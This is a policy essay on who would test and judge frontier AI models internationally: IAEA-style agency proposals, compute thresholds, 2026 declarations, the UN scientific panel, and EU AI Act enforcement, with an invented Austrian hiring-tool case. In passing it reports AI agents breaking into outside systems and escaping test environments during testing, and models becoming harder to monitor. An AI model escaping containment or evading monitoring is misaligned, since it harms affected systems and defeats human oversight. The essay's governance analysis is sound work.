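An AI agency that tested only the models companies submitted would have the same weakness as the IAEA before 1991, when it mainly inspected what states declared. A company could submit the model it planned to sell and keep a stronger one for its own research. METR's October review of Anthropic was partly meant to examine that second kind of model, but METR had no direct access to it. An agency would therefore need a way to learn that a model existed before it could ask to test it.

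### Who would test and who would judge

The comparison with the IAEA goes back at least to October 2023, when Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, and others called for an AI safety treaty before the first global AI safety summit. PRWeb's *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* (2023) lists among their demands a "compliance commission" with a role similar to the IAEA's. Later proposals describe in more detail how such a body would work.

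In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes building an International AI Agency gradually out of the national institutes. The institutes would start by evaluating frontier models and strengthening the international network that links them. Governments would develop common safeguards at the AI summits. The agency would then monitor whether states complied, and would try out audits and inspections of data centres only at the end.

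Under Belfield's plan, companies in each country would notify their government before a large training run, independent testers would evaluate the model, and the national regulator would decide whether the company could release it. The international agency would certify each country's regime, and a country without certification could not import the most advanced chips. The plan is thus closer to jurisdictional certification than its nickname, "an IAEA for AI", suggests, although it relies on chips where Trager and colleagues rely mainly on trade bans.

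*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "conditional" treaty under which any developer that trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to undergo audits of the model, its information security and its governance. An international network of national institutes would oversee the audits and could pause the model's development if it judged the risk unacceptable.

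Such a network would need a rule for disagreements, because one institute could clear a model that another wanted to pause. If the developer's home institute had a veto, little would change from today. If any single institute could order a pause, a government could use its institute to stop a company from a rival country. A majority vote would avoid both problems, but it would make a technical question political, as in the vote on Iran.

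In 2023 Ross Gruetzemacher, Alan Chan and colleagues proposed an international consortium for risk evaluations, made up of AI developers and outside evaluators. They thought that evaluators were too few, duplicated one another's work and had poor incentives. The consortium would coordinate testing and help manage the companies' own scaling policies. It would be easier to start than a treaty, but developers would belong to the body that organised checks on them.

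Singapore's proposal most clearly separates setting standards from establishing facts. In September 2026 its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, called for a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that he pointed to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency, for technical standards and to the IAEA for verification. The proposal leaves open whether one country would have to recognise another's evaluation and whether an international body would have enforcement powers of its own.

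| Arrangement | Who writes the test | Who runs it | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | The IAEA and each state, by agreement | The state keeps accounts; IAEA inspectors verify them | The IAEA's Board of Governors |
| Agency built from institutes (Belfield) | National institutes and governments at summits | National institutes and other independent testers | National regulators judge models; the agency judges states |
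| Conditional treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | The treaty sets the computing threshold | Auditors overseen by national institutes | The network of institutes, which can order a pause |
| Evaluation consortium | Developers and evaluators together | Outside evaluators | Mostly the companies, through their own policies |
| Singapore's convention | The ITU or a body like it | The IAEA or a body like it | Still open |

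*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes halting dangerous advances in capability while keeping today's safe applications available. The agreement would rely mainly on limits on the size of training runs, which inspectors would verify by tracking chips. This is closer to what the IAEA does, because inspectors would count something physical and would not have to judge how dangerous a particular model was.

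But someone must still choose the limit, and the proposals differ widely. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed thresholds for special oversight ranging from 10^21 operations (Miotti and Wasil) to 10^25 (the campaign group PauseAI). By Belfield's figures, GPT-2 took about 2 × 10^21 operations to train and GPT-4 about 2 × 10^25, so the lowest threshold would have covered GPT-2 and the highest would begin at roughly half of GPT-4's total. One draft treaty would also ban every model above 2.5 × 10^25 operations, slightly more than GPT-4 used.

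Computing power is only a rough guide to what a trained model can do, so most of these proposals use it to decide which models need closer examination. That examination is subject to the weaknesses of testing. Scholefield and colleagues quote AISI's statement that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. They also describe an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that low scores are more informative than high ones. A model that cannot answer hard biology questions is probably not much help to someone building a bioweapon, but a model that can answer them may not be much help either. Righetti wants tests whose results would convince a sceptical minister, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts get further with the model than without it.

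Miotti and Wasil would instead make the developer prove that its model is safe. This choice could matter more than who runs the test, because when tests are inconclusive, the developer can continue if the agency has to prove danger but must stop if the developer has to prove safety. An agency could expect many inconclusive cases, given how wide the intervals around METR's and AISI's results were.

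### What governments and scientists asked for in 2026

No government has adopted any of these designs, but several groups of governments made joint requests in the autumn of 2026, after AI agents broke into outside systems during testing.

On 21 September, leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the Finnish president's office published. There were 22 signatories because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries a day later in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

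The signatories asked companies for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluation by "qualified evaluators granted sufficient access to assess risks". They asked governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They asked UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when a model crossed a capability threshold.

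The leaders firmly request common standards but leave fact-finding powers as a possibility for later. They did not say who would qualify the evaluators, or whether the new institution would do the verifying itself or only help others do it. The last function, convening states when a model crosses a threshold, also requires someone to establish that the model has crossed it, and a company or its government may deny it. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the statement is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds.

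The October letter from scientists is narrower and more specific. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* reports 463 signatories from 34 countries. They asked organisations that develop or test models capable of cyberattacks to keep those models "air-gapped" (cut off from outside networks) until better containment methods exist. An international body would standardise those methods. Companies would have to report containment failures to the body, which would "record and track" them and eventually publish them.

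Companies would supply the facts in the registry. The scientists' three recommendations do not give the body power to enter a laboratory, demand logs or decide between a company and a victim who disagree about what happened. The arrangement would resemble nuclear safeguards with accounts but no inspectors. A public registry would still be useful, because a victim or former employee could compare an entry with what they knew, but it would do little about incidents that nobody reported.

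The Paris text of 9 November added commitments from companies. The version in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states, including Britain, France and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, as signatories. BetaKit had earlier reported six states and ten companies in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Neither the United States nor China signed.

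The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and tools. They would publish "non-sensitive findings" in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. They also acknowledged that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links the national institutes, could help make results comparable.

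The signatories relied on national authorities to establish the facts. Companies are to comply with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, with oversight by those authorities and independent third-party evaluation. Developers agreed to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements. SecureBio got four days to test Astra under existing arrangements, so this wording protects the companies more than the evaluators. The signatories mention an international mechanism only in the passage on incidents, where they would explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

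The repository could be the most useful part of the Paris text. If AISI and another institute published results for the same model in the same format, outsiders could see whether the two had used different token budgets or scored cheating differently. But the publishers would decide what counted as sensitive, and a standard like the one Anthropic applied to METR's report would leave fairly little in the repository.

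Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, told Global News (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*) that he had nothing against the declaration but that it would never work without follow-up by regulators. Japan's prime minister said after the meeting that states could monitor models in different ways, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

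Britain plans to take up AI standards in 2027, when it chairs the G20 group of large economies. NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN in September that he wanted "a single set of global principles and standards". His model was the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when it set up small working groups to write principles for each country to put into effect, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas* (2026). For AI, this would mean a common standard with national checks.

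By the end of November the plan was called the Manchester Compact. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) lists human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks among the compact's aims, and Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control* (2026) adds "independent verification of development". A British inspector, an American contractor or an international agency could each provide independent verification, so negotiators still have to settle the main question of who would do it.

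The British government is also putting the compact ahead of a dedicated AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This order has some merit, because a national rule might clash with a later international one. But Burnham has conceded that the world cannot wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027, and a domestic law giving AISI a right of access to models would not have to wait for that summit.

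### The UN's scientific panel

The United Nations already has a body that gathers evidence about AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize winner, co-chair the panel.

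The panel's task is to analyse existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI and summarise it in an annual report. The General Assembly asked for reports relevant to policy without prescribing it. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* compared the panel to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. The Assembly wanted the first report for the opening meeting of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a statement on behalf of the EU, calls this the first dedicated meeting of all UN members on the subject.

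The yearly report covers the whole field, from benefits to dangers, so it can give only limited space to any one model. The panel can pool dozens of studies and conclude that models in general are getting better at cyberattacks, and a weak study does little damage to that conclusion if the others point the same way. Unlike a panel that summarises research, a body that rules on whether a particular model has crossed a line must have that model, in a known version, and a rule that says what counts as success. It must also give the company a chance to reply, since the company stands to lose a release or a market.

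Leading companies release new models every couple of months, so a yearly report will often describe models they have already replaced.

The panel has commented on a single event, in which OpenAI's agents reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Biometric Update quotes the panel as calling it "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of a path to losing control. The panel was giving an expert judgement of what the incident means, based on facts from other organisations. It had no power to question the staff or demand the logs.

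The General Assembly has scheduled an informal plenary on responsible AI for 15 December 2026. According to Biometric Update, it is meant to build political support before the next Global Dialogue, in May 2027. An informal plenary is a discussion and cannot set up an agency. Negotiations on a convention would need a resolution. By late November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had asked for such a resolution in support of Singapore's proposal.

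### Counting chips and counting models

Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, thinks an IAEA for AI is unlikely because verification is almost technically impossible. He told Lenta.ru (*Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили*, 2026) that advanced work may be secret and that the technology has many users, spreads quickly and fits into many other systems.

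Belfield would track the hardware used to train AI models. Training a frontier model takes huge, expensive and visible data centres, and he expects that regulators would need to watch only 5 to 10 companies. Many steps in the supply chain for advanced chips have one to three producers, while the sensitive nuclear goods that exporting states control have 6 to 59 manufacturers each. He proposes a registry that gives each advanced chip an identity, followed by random audits of who holds the chips. Auditors could also send cryptographic challenges to random chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run, and the auditor would learn nothing else about its work. The registry would also help with the problem that Iraq exposed, because inspectors would have a reason to look elsewhere if chips were missing from the declared data centres.

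Counting chips is a good way to check training but a weak way to check anything that happens afterwards. Nuclear accounting works because plutonium taken from a building is missing from it. A model is a file that can be copied without removing the original, so a stocktake would not reveal the theft. Belfield accepts that his plans would be much less attractive if companies learned to train models with less computing power or across many sites. Counting chips also cannot settle a dispute like the one over GPT-5.6 Sol, where everyone knew the model existed but disagreed about what it could do.

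### Secrets and the strongest states

The IAEA has long inspected sites that contain secret technology. Designs for enrichment centrifuges are valuable to companies and to anyone who wants a bomb, so in the 1980s governments and the IAEA agreed on limited visits to the halls that house the machines. These visits let inspectors check, without studying the centrifuges closely, that a plant is not making highly enriched uranium. An AI agency could similarly run its tests on a company's own computers without ever holding a copy of the model.

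However, some AI findings are themselves sensitive, such as the details that Anthropic redacted from METR's report or a method for getting past a model's defences. An agency could limit such material to a few staff, as Trager and colleagues suggest for the secrets behind standards, but governments that distrusted the agency could not then check its conclusions.

The nuclear precedent is not very encouraging when it comes to the most powerful states. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear powers, and they accept IAEA inspection only at sites they choose to offer. Inspectors therefore mainly check that other countries are not building nuclear weapons. An AI agency that copied this arrangement could inspect the countries with the most advanced models only at sites those countries offered.

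Neither the United States nor China joined the September statement. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reports that President Trump had promised that weekend not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that "You cannot govern a technology you do not understand". This is a better argument against fixing detailed rules now than against an agency that tests models, since testing is one way to understand them.

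Governments could start without the great powers and let them join later. In IPS Journal, a former G20 negotiator proposes an AI institution with an independent technical body. The model is the OECD's anti-bribery convention, where such a body prepares an assessment of each country and members approve it by "consensus minus one", so the country under review cannot block it alone. This would be an improvement on a home-state veto, but it would bind only states that have joined.

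Britain, France and Japan, three of the large AI powers that Stanciuc listed as missing in September, signed in Paris seven weeks later. The Paris text required less of them because it dropped the proposed institution. The organisers also stayed in contact with the US government, and ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) lists the US Treasury Secretary among the participants. The United States and China have discussed their own channel for AI concerns, which could carry warnings quickly but would not let either side check the other's claims.

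American companies may sign agreements that their government will not, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft did in Paris, but their consent is not enough on its own. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that in October the Trump administration lifted a block on American labs giving AISI early access to their models. If Washington could stop companies from sharing models with a close ally, it could also stop them from sharing with an international agency. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026) lists American reservations among the obstacles to Burnham's compact, along with China's ambitions and a tight timetable.

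### Whether existing law is enough

Some opponents see no need for a new body. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Bengio, did not sign the scientists' letter and regards the recent incidents mainly as engineering failures. The signatories partly agree, and described some incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. If such lapses explain most of the incidents, companies could fix much of the problem with better sandboxes, the closed environments in which they test models. But someone would still have to find out which incidents were ordinary lapses, and so far the company responsible has usually done this itself.

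Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters in October that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. Unlike the September and Paris texts, the Act is binding and has authorities to enforce it, and it already covers the EU states that signed those texts. But it applies to models that companies put on the European market, and Biometric Update notes that the recent incidents all happened during testing, before customers had the systems. Whether Virkkunen is right depends on how far the EU's powers extend into company laboratories, and on who establishes the facts when the Commission and a national authority could both claim that role.

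## The EU AI Act: European standards, national and EU findings

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, assigns setting standards and establishing facts to different bodies. European standards organisations write technical rules at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. National authorities in the 27 member states are responsible for investigating most AI systems, while the Commission's AI Office investigates general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. If two member states disagree about a system, the Commission must decide between them within a fixed time.

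The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Omnibus, changed this division. It postponed many of the Act's rules and moved some investigations from the member states to Brussels. It came into force on 27 July 2026. The AI Office and the national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

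### Who writes the standards

Since 1985, the EU has regulated products by setting essential requirements in law and leaving the technical detail to European standards, as the European Ombudsman recounts. The AI Act applies much the same method to high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, credit scoring, policing and schools, and AI that acts as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Providers, the companies that develop these systems and put them on the market, must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and examine their data for bias, but the Act gives no figure for either.

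Any figure would come from a harmonised standard, which is a European standard that the Commission has requested and then listed in the EU's Official Journal. Under *Article 40* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a system built to such a standard is presumed to comply with the requirements of the Act that the standard covers. A company may choose not to follow the standard, but it must then show by other means that it meets the law. If it follows the standard, a regulator that doubts its compliance has to show what is wrong.

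Two private associations, CEN and CENELEC, write the AI standards in a joint committee of experts from national standards bodies. The European Commission's request for these standards covers ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. *Article 41* lets the Commission write its own substitute, called a common specification, if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline or produce standards that deal inadequately with fundamental rights, and if no suitable standard is expected soon. A common specification carries the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard.

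Developers of general-purpose models currently work from a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories can rely on the code to show that they comply with the Act, but it gives them no presumption of conformity. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve the code by a formal legal act, so the Commission now publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate.

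The code's safety chapter requires developers of the most advanced models to set their own criteria for acceptable risk, so the European standard for frontier models largely leaves each company to write its own. Anthropic had already done this when it set its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Under the Act, though, the Commission can find a company's criteria inadequate, a power METR did not have.

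### Late standards, and different ones

The Commission originally wanted the high-risk standards by April 2025, but the committee struggled to agree even on the scope of some of them. According to a Commission page copied by Longterm Wiki, on 30 October 2025 prEN 18286 on quality management became the first draft to reach public enquiry. National standards bodies comment and vote on drafts at this stage.

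In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council cited the late standards and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons for delay. The requirements for hiring tools and other systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. These dates apply whether or not the standards are ready. If the standards are late again, companies will have to meet the requirements without the presumption of conformity or rely on common specifications.

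CEN and CENELEC often save time by adopting ISO and IEC's international standards. They could not simply do that for the AI Act, because the Act and ISO define risk differently. The Act, as marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. ISO's general vocabulary and its guidance on AI risk define risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which in practice are those of the organisation using the standard.

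If a hiring tool wrongly rejects one good applicant in 50, a manager following the ISO approach could record this as a small legal and reputational risk and accept it. The Act requires the provider to start from the effect on the rejected applicants. A careful manager would also consider that effect under the ISO approach, which doesn't require it.

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work, but a company certified against it can still sell a product that breaks EU law. European drafters wrote prEN 18286 specifically for the Act's quality management requirements. A developer that sells in Europe and Japan may therefore need two sets of paperwork, which supporters of a single international standard want to avoid. The two sets may overlap a good deal, because the Act tells the drafters to take account of international standards that are consistent with "Union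 values". Governments that regard the remaining differences as trade barriers can complain to the World Trade Organization.

### Who finds the facts

For most systems on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, including hiring tools, the provider makes the first finding by assessing its own product before selling it. Only biometric systems on the list may need an assessment by an outside body. Public investigators usually get involved later, when someone complains or an incident draws attention.

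| What is under investigation | Who establishes the facts | Who can overrule the finding |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | The AI Office | The EU's courts |
| Systems whose provider, or its corporate group, also made the underlying model | The AI Office, with some exceptions | The EU's courts |
| Systems in very large online platforms and search engines | The AI Office | The EU's courts |
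| Most other systems | National market surveillance authorities | The Commission, if someone objects, and the courts |
| Systems that EU institutions use | The European Data Protection Supervisor | The EU's courts |

Market surveillance authorities are the national bodies that check products already on the market. They can demand a provider's documentation and its training and testing data. They can also see the source code if they need it to judge compliance and other checks have not been enough. If an investigation stalls because a system runs on another company's general-purpose model, the authority can ask the AI Office to obtain the missing information, and the AI Office has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant. Few national institutes that test models elsewhere have comparable rights.

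The Omnibus gave the EU more control over the areas in the second and third rows of the table. The original Act let the AI Office supervise systems whose model came from the same provider. The Office's competence is now exclusive, extends to companies in the same group, and covers AI on the largest platforms. National authorities still supervise several sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure, policing, border control, finance, the courts and regulated products such as medical devices.

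For example, if a small Estonian company builds a hiring tool on a model licensed from OpenAI, a national authority investigates the company. If OpenAI builds the same tool, or if the tool is part of LinkedIn, only the AI Office can investigate the provider. National authorities still supervise outside employers that use the tool. The AI Office could therefore find that OpenAI built the tool properly while an Austrian authority finds that a hospital used it badly, and both could be right.

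A national authority that suspects that an OpenAI tool breaks the Act can ask the AI Office to investigate. The Office has up to four months to say whether it will. If it declines, the national authority cannot take over the case, because it has no jurisdiction over the provider. The argument for centralising enforcement is that a single office can build expertise and treat the biggest companies consistently, but a state with good evidence now depends on the Office making its case a priority.

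For the AI systems it supervises, the AI Office can inspect company premises in the EU, question staff and order access to the system. A national judge may review whether an inspection is arbitrary or excessive, but not whether the investigation was necessary. Before declaring a violation, the Office must give the company its preliminary findings. It can also close a case by accepting binding commitments from the company, which could end the dispute without a formal finding about what the system did.

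### A contested ban, step by step

Suppose that in early 2028 the Austrian authority receives complaints about the Estonian tool. The tool ranks applicants, and employers interview those near the top. Suppose also that the harmonised standard requires women to reach the shortlist at no less than 80% of the rate for men, measured across all applicants. I invented both the case and the standard, although the 80% figure resembles a rule of thumb in American employment law.

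| Applicants in the test | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Women's rate as a share of men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| No career break | 270 of 900 (30%) | 210 of 700 (30%) | 100% |
| Career break | 20 of 100 (20%) | 30 of 300 (10%) | 50% |
| All applicants | 290 of 1,000 (29%) | 240 of 1,000 (24%) | 83% |

The tool passes the standard at 83%. But among people who took a career break, women reach the shortlist half as often as men, and a gap that large would arise by chance in fewer than one test in 100. Estonia's authority points to the bottom row, and Austria's points to the row above it.

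The procedure that follows has five steps.

| Step | Who acts | Ordinary time limit | If the Act bans the practice outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the system | Austria's authority | None | None |
| Correct or withdraw it | The company | At most 15 working days | At most 15 working days |
| Restrict it and notify the others | Austria's authority | Without undue delay | Without undue delay |
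| Object | Another state's authority, or the Commission | 3 months from the notification | 30 days from the notification |
| Decide whether the measure is justified | The Commission | 6 months from the notification | 60 days from the notification |

Austria's authority first evaluates the tool against all the Act's requirements, paying particular attention to vulnerable groups, as the European Commission's summary of *Article 79* explains. Because the suspected harm is discrimination, the authority must also work with the national bodies that protect fundamental rights. It then orders the company to fix the tool or withdraw it. The company refuses because its product meets the standard.

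Austria provisionally bans the tool on its market and, on 3 April 2028, notifies the Commission and the other states. The notification must include the company's arguments and state whether Austria blames the provider or the standard. Under the European Commission's online text of *Article 81*, Estonia has until 3 July to object, and the Commission has until 3 October to decide. Both periods run from the notification, so if Estonia objects on the last day, the Commission has three months left to examine the case. For a banned practice, such as inferring applicants' emotions in a video interview, it could have as little as 30 days.

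If nobody objects, the law treats Austria's ban as justified and the other states must also restrict the tool. A finding by one authority can therefore take effect across the EU without anyone repeating the test. This avoids 27 investigations into one product, but it relies on the other authorities reading their notifications carefully. An authority with too few AI specialists to challenge a weak finding may let it through.

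Estonia objects, and the Commission consults both the national authorities and the company. The EU's scientific panel of independent experts can help the Commission. Article 81 requires the Commission to evaluate the national measure but does not specify how far it should re-examine Austria's facts. The Commission might repeat the test on new applicants or only check that Austria's method was reasonable. If the case reached the EU's courts, they would probably look mainly for a clear error in the Commission's assessment, since they usually defer to it on complex technical questions.

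If the Commission finds the ban unjustified, for example because Austria's sample was unrepresentative, Austria must lift it. If it finds the ban justified, all other member states must take appropriate restrictive measures, such as withdrawing the tool. Until the Commission decides, the tool remains banned in Austria and on sale in Estonia, and the Act sets no consequence for a late decision.

This procedure deals with a weakness of jurisdictional certification, under which the company's home state would normally decide on its licence. Any state can investigate a product on its own market, so Estonia cannot protect its company from Austria's investigation. EU data protection law instead gives the lead in cross-border cases to the authority where a company has its main European base, which has concentrated many of the largest cases in Ireland.

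But the procedure also pushes towards one answer for the whole EU, even if conditions differ. Women's careers, parental leave and the pool of applicants vary between countries, so the tool might discriminate in Austria but not in Estonia. States have some room to decide which measures are "appropriate", for instance by requiring a warning instead of a withdrawal, but the procedure works better for defects that the tool has everywhere than for harms that depend on where employers use it.

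### When the standard is at fault

In the Austrian case, both sides agree on the figures. The company followed the standard, whose drafters did not foresee the effect of career breaks. If the Commission upholds the ban and attributes the failure to the standard, it must also open a review of the standard under Article 11 of the EU's standardisation regulation.

The Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the standard's reference in the Official Journal, and can ask CEN and CENELEC to revise the standard. It decides on Austria's ban by itself, but it needs a vote by a committee of national representatives to restrict or withdraw the reference. The member states therefore have more say over the standard than over the finding that exposed its weakness.

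Withdrawing the standard would not immediately make the tools of companies that relied on it illegal, but those companies would lose the presumption and have to show by other means that they comply. A partial withdrawal might be better. It could, for example, keep the presumption for the standard's record-keeping rules and remove it for the 80% test. Writing a better test would take longer, and regulators would have to judge other hiring tools without one in the meantime.

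Two related procedures cover other cases. Article 80 lets a national authority challenge a provider's claim that its system is not high-risk. The Estonian company might claim, for instance, that its tool only sorts applications into folders. Article 82 lets an authority act against a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk. The Commission again decides whether the measure is justified.

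None of this can happen to a real hiring tool yet, at least over the high-risk requirements, which do not apply until December 2027.

### Private bodies and value questions

Whoever set the threshold at 80%, measured across all applicants, decided how much unequal treatment the law would normally tolerate. Critics of the Act object to private associations making such choices. Companies can afford to send staff to years of committee meetings, while trade unions and charities often cannot. The experts have no democratic mandate, and the associations have traditionally charged for their standards. A parliament that votes for a right to non-discrimination might not expect a technical committee to decide what that right means.

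The Commission replies that it supervises the work. According to its *General FAQ*, it writes the request that starts each standard, sends observers to the committees and attaches an annex linking the standard's clauses to the legal requirements, but it does not draft the text. The Commission can also refuse to list a standard, and member states and the European Parliament can formally object to one. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public interest required access to some harmonised standards, which weakened the complaint about secrecy.

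These controls can catch a standard that ignores bias. They are less useful against one that sets a generous but defensible threshold, because an observer who thinks 80% is too low has no legal figure to compare it with. If Parliament had written a figure into the Act, it would have had the same trouble as the drafters in foreseeing career breaks, and the figure would have been harder to change later. If the drafters standardised only the measurement and left the threshold to each provider, the value judgement would pass from the committee to the company that profits from the tool.

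Austria's ban is a better reply to the critics than anything in the drafting process. Companies that follow the standard are presumed to comply with the law, but a public authority can rebut that presumption with evidence about the people affected. To do so, the authority must be willing to look beyond the standard's checklist, and an understaffed one may not be. The critics are therefore mostly right about ordinary cases, where nobody looks further, and less so about contested ones.

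### Models, the scientific panel and the first requests

The AI Office, rather than a national authority, supervises general-purpose models. It can require a provider to supply documents. If these are not enough, or if it suspects a serious risk at EU level, it can test the model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access that can extend to the source code. It can then ask the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can impose fines.

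The scientific panel, which has 60 members according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, is made up of independent experts. It can alert the AI Office when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. An alert can prompt an official investigation of that model, though the AI Office may decide not to act on it. The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a provider, but it cannot test a model on its own authority. The UN's scientific panel mainly reports once a year on published research and cannot prompt such an investigation.

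The AI Office sent its first requests for information in August 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by the lawyer Andreas Mätzler, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests concerned safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of released models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor joined the Office's informal talks.

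According to Mätzler, the requests were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Omnibus, a company may decline to answer a simple request about an AI system, but it risks a fine if it answers falsely. Mondaq describes requests to model providers as legally binding. This fits Article 91 of the Act, which requires providers to supply what the Commission asks for.

In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), relaying the technology site Heise, linked the requests to incidents in which models had escaped their test environments. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there were, which ones affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. On 24 November, Uuk described the Commission as still gathering information,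 while campaigners were urging it to move on to evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market.

Osborne Clarke's text shows that the Act does not cover research, testing or development of a model before it goes on the market, which bears on Virkkunen's claim that the Act is enough to deal with rogue AI. The exclusion does not apply to "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system in its intended use, so it probably doesn't cover an agent's escape from a closed test. The Commission has a better case if the model is already on the market, because the provider must then manage its systemic risks and report serious incidents. A model that a company keeps for its own research may fall entirely outside the Act.

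The AI Office also cannot enter premises outside the EU. Within the EU, it can enter them only to inspect AI systems under its supervision. For models, the Act lets it request information and test remotely, but not carry out inspections. It must therefore rely heavily on what American companies send it. The threat of losing the European market gives them a strong reason to reply, but a weaker one when the model was never meant to be sold there.

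### Staff and equipment

The national half of the system started late. Member states were supposed to name their authorities by August 2025, and a year later legislators still cited delays in setting them up as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The states have also organised the work differently. Spain created a dedicated AI agency, while Ireland divided the work among more than a dozen existing regulators. Ireland's approach sensibly puts the banking regulator in charge of banking AI, but it spreads AI specialists thinly.

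Differences in capacity between national authorities matter more under the safeguard procedure than they would if each state's findings applied only within its own borders. A few well-equipped authorities could do most of the investigating for the whole EU, which might work well if the others can still recognise a bad finding. The Omnibus allows the AI Office to use national investigators and outside experts. It also calls for adequate resources for the Office, but subject to the EU's ordinary budget procedure.

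The AI Office also has to be able to check what companies tell it. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, argue in an open letter summarised by Uuk that the most demanding obligations depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to verify these, including claims about computing power and evaluation results. According to etailment, the Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it need not rely only on companies' statements, and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this. The AI Office also takes part in joint tests with national institutes outside the EU, where the Commission cannot settle a disagreement by decision.

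## Joint testing by national AI institutes

The AI Office tests models with institutes outside the EU through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Network has ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and met in San Francisco that month. In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, adopted the current name and made Britain the coordinator. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

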